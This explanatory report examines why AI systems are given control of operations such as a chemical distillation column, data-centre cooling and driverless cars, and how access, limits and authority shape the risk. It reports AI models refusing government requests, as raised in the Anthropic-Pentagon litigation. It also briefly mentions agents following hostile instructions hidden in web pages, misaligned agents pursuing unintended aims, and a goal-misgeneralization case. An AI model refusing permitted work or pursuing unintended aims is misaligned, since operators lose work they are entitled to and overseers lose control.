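# Why AI systems are put in control of consequential operations, and how deployment decisions shape the risk

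## What it means for an AI system to control an operation

An AI system controls an operation when its output changes that operation without a person having to carry out the change, for example by moving a valve, stopping a payment or restarting a server. Simpler automation has done this for decades, but chemical plants, data centres, vehicle makers, trading firms, public agencies and AI laboratories now also give this authority to systems that learned their behaviour from data. A *handover* is the step in which an AI system gains authority to act on something that people or simpler automation acted on before.

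At its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials handed control of a single distillation column to an AI system. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Quality suffers if the liquid level in the column swings, and the plant wastes energy and money if the column draws a lot of steam when waste heat would have been enough. Two valves control both the liquid level and the use of steam. Operators used to adjust them about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that the AI's supplier sponsored. Rain or snow could upset the balance at any time, and a person cannot work both valves at once, as a member of the production team says in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

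Authority over those valves can pass to an AI by degrees.

| Step | What the AI does | What the operator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | Predicts the liquid level an hour from now | Decides on a response and moves the valves |
| Recommendation | Proposes a position for each valve | Judges the proposal and enters the positions |
| Action after approval | Prepares a command and sends it once the operator accepts | Accepts or refuses each command |
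| Action under supervision | Sets both valves continuously | Watches, and can step in |
| Action alone | Sets both valves continuously | Attends to other work |

Using an AI system for forecasts or recommendations is *advisory use*, because a person still carries out the action. Under *human approval*, the system acts only after a person agrees, whereas under *human supervision* it acts unless a person stops it. This difference is important because, if nobody responds, only the supervised system goes ahead.

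ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, the automation company that developed the AI, gave it control of the column in stages. They trained the AI on a simulator of the plant, and engineers checked its behaviour against plant data. For six months, operators then reviewed the valve positions it proposed and typed in the ones they accepted. After that the AI set the valves itself, and it has done so in routine production for more than four years. The companies skipped the approval step in this table and did not reach the last row, because operators can still switch the AI off.

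How much control passes to the AI also depends on what it sets. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes an AI that enters target values, such as a desired liquid level, from one that enters valve positions. When the AI enters a target, an older controller still works out how to reach it. On the Yokkaichi column, the AI works this out itself and enters the valve positions.

Engineers have long used scales to rank how much autonomy a system has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment, through the levels of driving automation that car makers and regulators use, to recent scales for AI agents. One of the recent scales, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.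 The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the AI is. A program that can only do sums but runs all day with nobody watching has much more autonomy than a very capable system that must ask before every action.

It is hard to say where industry stands on such scales. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* cites a Schneider Electric survey in which 400 executives rated their energy and chemical companies 3.52 on average, on a scale where 5 means a largely self-directing plant. It also quotes a software supplier, Sundeep Ravande, many of whose customers still rely on paper, binders and walkie-talkies. The survey is probably less reliable than Ravande's account because the executives were rating their own companies.

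### Closed loops, fixed rules and learned controllers

The column's valves are part of its *operational technology*, the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic unit of operational technology, the control loop. A sensor measures something, here the liquid level. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command. An actuator, here a valve, carries out the command, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. *Closed-loop control* by AI means that an AI acts as the controller and no person approves each command.

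A closed loop does not need AI. Most basic loops in chemical plants run on proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which dates from 1922. Writing e for the gap between the target and the measurement, a PID controller computes:

command = K₁ × e + K₂ × (e added up over time) + K₃ × (how fast e is changing)

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to error that has persisted, and the third to error that is growing or shrinking. Once an engineer has picked the three constants, anyone can work out what the controller will do with a given history of errors. But *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that such a controller cannot take account of a constraint, such as a maximum reactor temperature, while it runs; engineers can only tune the constants so that the process tends to stay below the limit.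 Many plants therefore add advanced process control, a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sends new targets to the PID loops. At Yokkaichi, neither PID nor advanced process control could handle the two valves.

A learned controller comes about differently. In reinforcement learning, the method Yokogawa used, a program tries out actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to improve the score. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, state the general problem. In slightly simplified form, it is to find the policy π that achieves

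minimum over π of E[ Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(xₜ is acceptable) ≥ 1 − δ

Here xₜ is the state of the process at time t (levels, temperatures), uₜ is the command (two valve positions), and φ is the penalty for undesirable results, such as a drifting level or wasted steam. The policy π is the rule that turns states into commands. E is the average over all random outcomes, and the designer will tolerate a probability of at most δ that the process leaves the acceptable range.

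So the engineer writes the score and training produces the rule, whereas in fixed-rule automation people write the rule themselves. A learned rule may surprise operators. During the first weeks at Yokkaichi, they rang a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A learned rule also lacks the guarantees that control engineers are used to. Bloor and colleagues note that a common way of handling constraints satisfies them only on average, which is typically not enough for engineering systems. For example, a column that stays within its pressure limit on average can still exceed it at times and burst. They also note that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure stability.

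### Three kinds of system

*Narrow learned controllers* like the one at Yokkaichi do one job in one place. They go wrong when the score they are trained on leaves out something that matters, or when conditions in the plant move away from those in training. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm jointly with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward function, which sets the score, the key to the method. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an example of the second problem in the International AI Safety Report. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have found the fault in its training record, because it had played perfectly in training. Conditions in a plant can also change, though more slowly, as equipment ages and raw materials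 vary.

*Predictive models* estimate which loan applicants will default, which benefit claims are fraudulent or which generators will fail next month. Many only advise, but a model controls an operation when its score itself triggers the refusal, the frozen payment or the shutdown. The characteristic error of these models is the false alarm, and false alarms are common when the event being predicted is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the honest ones. It will also stop 1,998 honest claims, so about 96 in every 100 people it stops have done nothing wrong. In joint guidance with seven other agencies, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, therefore tell infrastructure operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. A harder problem is that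 some of these errors leave no trace, since an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid.

*General-purpose agents* are AI systems, mostly built on large language models, that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, without a fixed script. The loop resembles the one on the column, except that nobody has listed in advance what the agent may measure or move. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that by early 2026 agents were being used for tasks ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage. An agent can invent a fact and act on it, misread a request and carry the mistake through many later steps, or follow hostile instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page. It may also be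 *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that no available technique could yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

Plant engineers have mostly kept agents away from the valves. Bryan DeBois, whose firm installs learned controllers, tells customers that they can use language models in the office but should keep them off the plant floor for now (*AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is*, Chemical Processing, 2026). CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. But an agent can influence a valve without controlling it directly. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), language-model agents choose the constants of a PID controller, the older fixed rule that still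 moves the valve.

### Access, permissions, hard limits and fallback

What an AI in control can do to the column depends on its access and permissions as well as the step it has reached. *Access* means the channels and resources through which it can affect the world. At Yokkaichi, this is a software link to the plant's control system, through which the AI receives sensor readings and sends valve positions. *Permissions* are the actions it may take through that access. If the link could reach every valve in the plant but the AI's account covered only two, its access would be wide and its permissions narrow, and it would take only one careless change to the account to let the AI move every valve. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) bases a method of managing risk on access, permissions and the setting in which the AI works.

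A *hard limit* is a bound or safety interlock, enforced outside the AI, that the AI's commands cannot override. One example is a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set threshold. Such a system is often wholly separate from the ordinary controls, so that a fault in one leaves the other working, although NIST notes that some newer products combine the two. A penalty for high pressure in the training score is not a hard limit, because the AI may learn to accept the penalty. ENEOS Materials kept its existing alarms and interlocks active and added rule-based limits on the AI. Engineers set thresholds only for hazards they have already identified, so a controller that stays within every threshold can still produce substandard butadiene for a week.

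*Fallback* means the people, procedures or simpler controls that can run the operation without the AI. Some designs switch to it automatically. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* describes a scheme in which a supervisory layer checks each action proposed by the learned controller against stability and safety conditions, and hands the process to a conventional controller if the action fails. At Yokkaichi, the staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. Normal operation of this column used to require a person to adjust two valves every 15 minutes, because the conventional controls had failed at the job. The fallback therefore depends on how well operators can still do that.

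### What makes an operation consequential

The same AI error can be trivial in one operation and disastrous in another, partly because the possible consequences differ in *severity*. A badly run distillation column may yield unsellable product, or it may release flammable gas.

*Speed* determines whether a person can intervene. The column's operators had minutes between adjustments. Other industrial loops complete a cycle in milliseconds, so a person supervising one mostly learns what has already happened. NIST observes that people may be unable to meet such timing reliably, which makes automatic control necessary.

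The *number of people affected* can extend well beyond those at the site. NIST gives the example of a failed communications network that leaves a power company unable to monitor its grid. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, the imbalance spreads, and the blackout reaches water treatment, refineries and pipelines. A model that decides benefit claims affects many people because it repeats the same mistake on everyone with a similar file, although the effects of each error may be modest and slow.

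*Difficulty of reversal* is the property easiest to overlook beforehand. An operator can close a valve again but cannot recover the gas already released. Similarly, a claimant who wins an appeal after losing their home does not necessarily get the home back.

### Four explanations of why control changes hands

A handover needs explaining when the operation scores high on these measures, and people explain it in four ways. On the performance view, organisations hand over control where AI does the work better or more cheaply than people or older automation, and otherwise keep it. On the competition view, firms hand over control sooner than they would choose to because their rivals do, and partly because some of the harm would fall on others. On the restraint view, liability, regulation and professional caution keep handovers well behind what the technology would allow. On the organisational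 drift view, often nobody decides to hand over control. Operators stop checking recommendations, temporary permissions stay in place, and systems that only gave advice end up in control.

These views differ on what happens after the handover. If supervisors can follow and correct an AI, handing over control to improve performance is fairly safe. If their attention and skill fade, control of the plant is better described as drifting to the AI. An accident should lead to tighter rules if restraint is stronger than competition, and to a short pause if it is weaker. An owner who chose AI for its results should be able to take back control when the results disappoint, unless the fallback no longer exists. These differences rest on a disagreement about where the risk comes from. If it comes mainly from the deployment, whoever sets the access, permissions and limits can keep it small, but if it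 comes mainly from the model's capability, limits that hold today may not hold against a stronger model.

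## Who decides to hand over control

ENEOS Materials owned the column at Yokkaichi, so it had the right to decide who or what would move the valves. But it relied on Yokogawa for the AI, and at many plants an owner would also have to satisfy a regulator and an insurer. Up to six parties have a say in a handover, and one organisation can fill two of the roles, as Yokogawa did by both developing and supplying the AI.

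| Party | What it can decide | What it can block | What it usually knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner or operator | Whether to use AI, on which equipment and within what limits | Any use on its own site | The process, its hazards and its past failures |
| Equipment vendor | Which AI features its products contain, and which are on by default | Uses that its products do not support | How the product performed in tests and at other sites |
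| AI developer | Whether to release a model, to whom and on what terms | Uses that break its terms, if it can detect them | How the model behaves in general, but often nothing about the site |
| Regulator | The rules and certificates for the operation | Operation without a required approval | What firms report and what inspectors find |
| Insurer | The price and conditions of cover | Nothing directly, though it can refuse cover | Past claims from many firms |
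| Worker | Which accounts, files and tools an agent may use | Single actions, if the agent has to ask first | The task at hand, but often not everything the account can reach |

The owner has the widest choice, but people within the company may disagree. Production managers may want steadier output, while safety engineers may refuse to sign off and the security team may worry about new connections to the plant. The owner also knows the plant in detail, including which valve sticks and how the column behaves in snow, but usually knows much less about how the AI came to behave as it does.

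A vendor can decide to give an AI system control before the owner has considered it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) reports that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It predicts that later devices will also use AI to modify control. Suppose a plant bought a conventional controller five years ago, and a software update now adds a learned component that retunes it. If the vendor turns this feature on by default, the owner can only decide whether to turn it off, and only after noticing it.

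The developer of a general-purpose model makes its decisions before anyone has chosen a plant to use it in. It can withhold the model, offer it only to some customers, or forbid some uses in its terms. But the model often reaches the plant through a vendor or contractor, so the developer may never learn what it controls.

Some laws, covered in a later section, let a regulator forbid an operator to hand control to an AI system. A regulator can also block a handover without any rule about AI. If a safety certificate requires the operator to explain what a control system did and why, a learned controller may not qualify because nobody can trace its decisions. The nine agencies warn owners about this, and add that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing.

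Insurers influence the decision to hand over control through what they charge and what they cover. An insurer can exclude losses that an AI causes, or cover them only if the plant keeps a working fallback. If an owner's lenders insist on insurance, an insurer can effectively block the deployment by refusing cover. But insurers base their prices on past claims, and learned controllers have probably produced too few claims to be much of a guide, so insurers have to rely on what the owner and the vendor tell them.

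The worker's decision is the smallest and quickest. A maintenance engineer might connect an agent to her own account so that it can summarise pump faults. If the same account can change alarm thresholds, she has also given the agent that power, in a few seconds and perhaps without knowing it. The agencies ask owners to log an AI's actions under an identity separate from any human user's. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a changed threshold will see only the engineer's name.

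### Formal and real authority

The party with the right to decide may have little influence on the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. They argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but if she is poorly informed, she may pick something worse, so it is rational for her to approve it.

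Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent (here a person or firm, not an AI), who investigates the options and recommends one. Let the principal be a plant manager and the agent a vendor proposing a learned controller. Each may or may not find out what the options are worth. Their expected gains are:

manager: E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of her checking

vendor: E × β × b + (1 − E) × e × b − cost of its investigation

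E is the probability that the manager becomes informed, and e is the probability that the vendor does. B is what the manager gains from the option she likes best, and b is what the vendor gains from its own favourite. The numbers α and β, between 0 and 1, measure how well their interests agree. If α is 0.8, the vendor's favourite gives the manager 80 per cent of B on average.

Suppose the manager has a 10 per cent chance of learning enough to judge for herself, and the vendor has a 90 per cent chance. She then makes her own choice in 10 cases out of 100. In 81 cases (0.9 × 0.9), only the vendor is informed, and she approves what it proposes. In the other 9, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The vendor therefore has real authority over most of the decisions the manager signs.

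She also has little reason to change this. With α at 0.8, raising her chance of being informed from 10 to 20 per cent gains her only 2.8 per cent of B, before subtracting the cost of the extra checking. If the vendor knew nothing, the same effort would gain her 10 per cent of B. So a manager with a competent vendor whose interests are close to hers will rationally check less. The vendor also gains less from investigating the more often the manager overrules it, which is why Aghion and Tirole treat some loss of control as necessary to encourage a subordinate's initiative.

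The manager may have only the vendor's test results to judge the controller by. If these show that it kept the liquid level in range for 99.5 per cent of simulated hours, she would want to know which disturbances the vendor simulated, whether it left out any runs, and whether the simulated valves were as worn as hers. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify without effort or expense, from soft information, which the other party cannot verify and has to treat as a suggestion. Test results that the manager cannot reproduce are closer to soft information. The six-month operator review at Yokkaichi gave the owner its own evidence, but took a good deal of staff time.

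The model is probably too favorable to vendors in assuming that an uninformed agent would rather admit ignorance and recommend doing nothing, because at least one of the options would hurt it badly. A vendor that recommends doing nothing loses a sale, and if the controller fails later, much of the damage falls on the plant.

In the paper, a subordinate also gains real authority when the manager is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when there are several superiors. A manager responsible for forty systems, for example, cannot study each of them. When there are several superiors, each gains only part of the benefit of stepping in. This last condition fits handovers well, because a regulator may assume that the insurer has examined the controller, while the insurer assumes that the owner has, and nobody challenges the vendor's account.

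Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the same idea to companies that use commercial language models for advice. The developer trains the model towards certain values, the company writes the prompts and designs the workflow, and the employee asks the questions. The company can adjust its own part but cannot undo the training. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for this arrangement, in which managers delegate judgement to a system whose limits another firm has set.

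Park also works out how firmly training can fix a recommendation. Let p be the probability that the model recommends its usual option when the prompt is neutral. To make it favour the other option, a company has to shift its behaviour by at least

½ × ln[ 1 ÷ (4p(1 − p)) ]

on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The result is 0.51 when p is 0.90, and 1.61 when p is 0.99. A small increase in the model's initial confidence therefore makes its recommendation much harder to reverse. Park tested models on 20 scenarios with two options each, including versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

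The experiments used hypothetical management decisions, and a company that trains and runs its own model avoids the problem. Customers also want some rigidity, because a model that anyone can talk out of a safety rule is dangerous. But the experiments suggest that a manager who keeps final approval may be choosing from a set of options that the developer has already narrowed.

### What the December 2025 guidance asks of owners

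The nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote mainly for the owners of critical infrastructure. Much of their advice would help an owner recover "real authority", although they do not use that term.

The agencies begin with the business case. An owner should first ask whether an established technology would do the job, and then compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety. It should also ask whether it has the staff to maintain an AI system. NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the test as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. In the agencies' fictional example, an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before adopting it, the owner sets targets of 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and a 10 per cent improvement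 in overall equipment effectiveness. The owner also requires false alarms to be rare enough that operators do not tire of them. Setting targets in advance gives the manager a standard that the vendor did not choose.

The agencies' advice on vendors consists mostly of things that owners should demand in contracts. CISA and its partners want vendors to:

- disclose which AI features a product contains, how they work and where the vendor hosts the models;
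- tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- accept limits on using the plant's data for training;
- say whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud;
- give the operator control over turning AI features on and off.

The second item covers more than ordinary reports of security flaws, because an AI can give dangerous advice even when no one has attacked it. The last gives the owner a remedy if an update adds an AI feature without notice. A large oil company can probably negotiate such terms, but a small water utility that buys standard equipment has much less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who can judge what the vendor discloses.

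The agencies ask owners to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, to log inputs and outputs, and to define safe behaviour in advance. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", because problems can escalate before operators notice them, but they do not forbid closed-loop control. The Yokkaichi controller would only partly fit their advice, because people supervise it but do not approve its actions.

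In the failsafe provisions, the agencies assume that the AI will fail at some point. They say owners should set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and should cover AI failures in their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

The agencies state that their document imposes no requirements, so it does not prevent an owner in a hurry from skipping the business case.

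### Developers' terms of use

Developers of general-purpose models set conditions through their usage policies, which customers accept by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 policies bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats infrastructure mainly as a possible target, and forbids customers from using its model, Claude, to disrupt power grids, water treatment and similar systems. Its human review rule covers other fields, such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance, where a qualified professional must check advice or decisions that affect consumers before they become final.

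A chemical company that let an agent open valves with no human review would therefore break OpenAI's terms. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would probably not need a professional's review, provided the use was otherwise lawful. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether an operator who only watches the agent counts as reviewing it. Anthropic's rule clearly requires human approval, but only in the fields it covers.

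How well such terms work depends on what the developer can see. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. Anthropic also cannot see the Defense Department's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department's systems, so it has to trust the department to follow the policy.

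### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested that promise. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the California order of 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms were looser than the commercial ones and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Under those terms the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

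That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

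Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied in public that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

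On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The department's case concerns the risk of military forces depending on a supplier's model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. A commander could then have to wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not to "a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.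 Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations.

Anthropic answered that it had no such control. It showed, without rebuttal, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It could change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Michael had also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to it.

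The majority at the federal appeals court in Washington saw the risk differently, noting that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

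The two accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic cannot intervene in a deployed model, but the training it does beforehand affects which requests the model will refuse, and Park's customers cannot undo that training. The department can test for refusals before it deploys a model, though no set of tests will cover every order a commander might give. One incident suggests that such refusals can be fixed. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

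The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. Judge Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, applied a statute that defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. As evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, she cited an email about a contract in which Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation.

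The appeals court reviewed the designation under a separate 2018 supply chain law and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The judges also disagreed with Judge Lin about motive. In their view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

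At the end of September, Anthropic was still excluded from military contracts. Judge Lin had blocked the government-wide ban and the order that barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, according to Defense News. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

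So far, a developer has been able to refuse to supply its model for a use that a government wants. Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic, so a government's power to do that is untested. But Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the use. Even Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose another vendor, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. A single developer's refusal is therefore effective only while no rival offers a comparable model on easier terms.

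Barring a military use can also be expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, a developer that bars a military use will risk losing the Pentagon as a customer, along with its contractors' business for military work.

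## The view that AI is given control because it performs better

Few handovers lead to a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Usually the owner wants the AI to have control, and says that it does the job better than the people or machinery that did it before. On the performance view, the stated reason is also the real one. Every operation already has a controller of some kind, and the owner replaces it only if an AI is cheaper, steadier, faster or safer.

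ENEOS Materials chose its column in roughly this way. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, told a conference in 2026 that his team did not want to replace conventional controls that worked well, Control Global reported. The team looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action and had a clear goal, useful data and a real effect on quality and energy use, and it found one column. If other owners choose this way, the boundary between human and AI control lies roughly where AI starts to perform better, and it moves as AI improves.

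Delay can also cause harm. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND compared releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release could prevent more harm. This finding assumes that early release does not slow later improvement. If an early accident led a government to ban the cars for ten years, waiting might have been better.

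Written as a rule, the performance view has an owner hand over control when

S + L > q × D

S is the yearly saving from letting the AI act instead of having people carry out its advice. L is the value of the labour this frees. The handover raises the yearly probability of a serious accident by q, and D is what such an accident would cost. People who hold this view think S and L are often large and easy to measure. They expect q to be close to zero, or negative where the AI prevents accidents that people would have caused.

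### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and human operators applied them. Two years later, the companies let a new version set the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

The operators had prompted the change. They said the advisory system had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. They already had the AI's judgement and wanted to be rid of the work of acting on it, which is L in the rule above, so they weren't complaining that people judged worse than the AI.

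Every five minutes, the direct-control system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and feeds it to neural networks, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy a set of safety constraints. It sends the chosen commands from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them and carries them out. The system can issue 288 sets of commands a day, which helps explain why people did not want to enter them by hand.

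Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- *Uncertainty estimation.* The AI works out how confident it is in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
- *Two-layer verification.* The AI's chosen actions have to pass a list of constraints that operators wrote, and then a second set in the local control system.
- *Continuous monitoring.* The system watches for violations of the safety constraints while the AI is in control.
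- *Automatic failover.* If a violation occurs, the plant goes to a neutral state.
- *Smooth transfer.* The change of control happens gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the cooling.
- *Constant communication.* The AI in the cloud stays in contact with the equipment on site, presumably so that a lost connection does not go unnoticed.
- *Rules and heuristics.* Conventional automation takes over when AI control ends.
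- *Human override.* Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands outrank the AI's.

The local constraints are hard limits, and the conventional automation is a fallback. This fallback was stronger than the one at Yokkaichi because Google's older controls could already cool the building by themselves. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability.

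When direct control began, each unit of cooling took 12 per cent less energy than it had historically. Nine months later the saving had grown to about 30 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data.

Both figures come from the period of direct control, so the rise from 12 to 30 per cent doesn't measure what Google gained by moving from advice to control. Measuring that gain would require the savings from the advisory system at the same sites, which Gamble and Gao do not give. The nine-month period also leaves out part of the year, which matters because cooling depends on the weather. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was impressed by how the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water. The percentages are savings on cooling,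 which is only part of a data centre's electricity use.

### The trial at Yokkaichi

Because conventional controls had failed, the operators at Yokkaichi adjusted the two valves by hand, with no machine to advise them. They had to work out how each adjustment would affect the level in the column, and step in again whenever something disturbed it. One of the team told Yokogawa that everyone wanted to automate the job.

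The proposal to use AI came from the vendor. In 2020 Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa was looking for a plant where his company could show that AI could control operations directly, as part of a project that Japan's economy ministry subsidised. He approached Masataka Masutani, whom he knew from a committee on the reliability of AI in plants, and Masutani's colleagues suggested the column, in a plant that then belonged to the chemical company JSR. In JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days*, Masutani gives the further motive that the people who keep petrochemical plants safe are ageing and there are too few to replace them.

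The trial ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The AI controlled the column for all 35 days without a person taking over, and the column produced no butadiene below standard. After a maintenance shutdown, the companies started an improved version in April and ran it for a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the composition of the raw material changed daily. Control Global reports that the column used about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. The AI keeps the liquid level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff want to get within 2 per cent.

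Manual control is a fair baseline here because the plant would otherwise have used it. But operators adjusted the valves only every 15 minutes or so, which left a lot of room for improvement. An owner whose conventional controls already work well should not expect to save 40 per cent, and Sakura does not suggest otherwise. The figure also covers one column and comes from the two companies that ran the project.

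Nobody appears to have published a count of the plants that now use learned controllers in this way. By 2018 Google's system was running in several data centres, and its developers hoped to use it in other industries. At Yokkaichi the AI has become routine, but when ENEOS Materials presented its work at Yokogawa's 2026 conference, its example was still the column from 2022. The production team wants to try AI next on the polymerisation process, which it expects to be difficult. A defender of the performance view can say that adoption is slow because PID control already handles most loops well, so an AI would do much better in only a few places. But adoption would also be slow if owners were holding back for fear of liability.

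### Driverless cars

AI has been given control on a much larger scale in driving. Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

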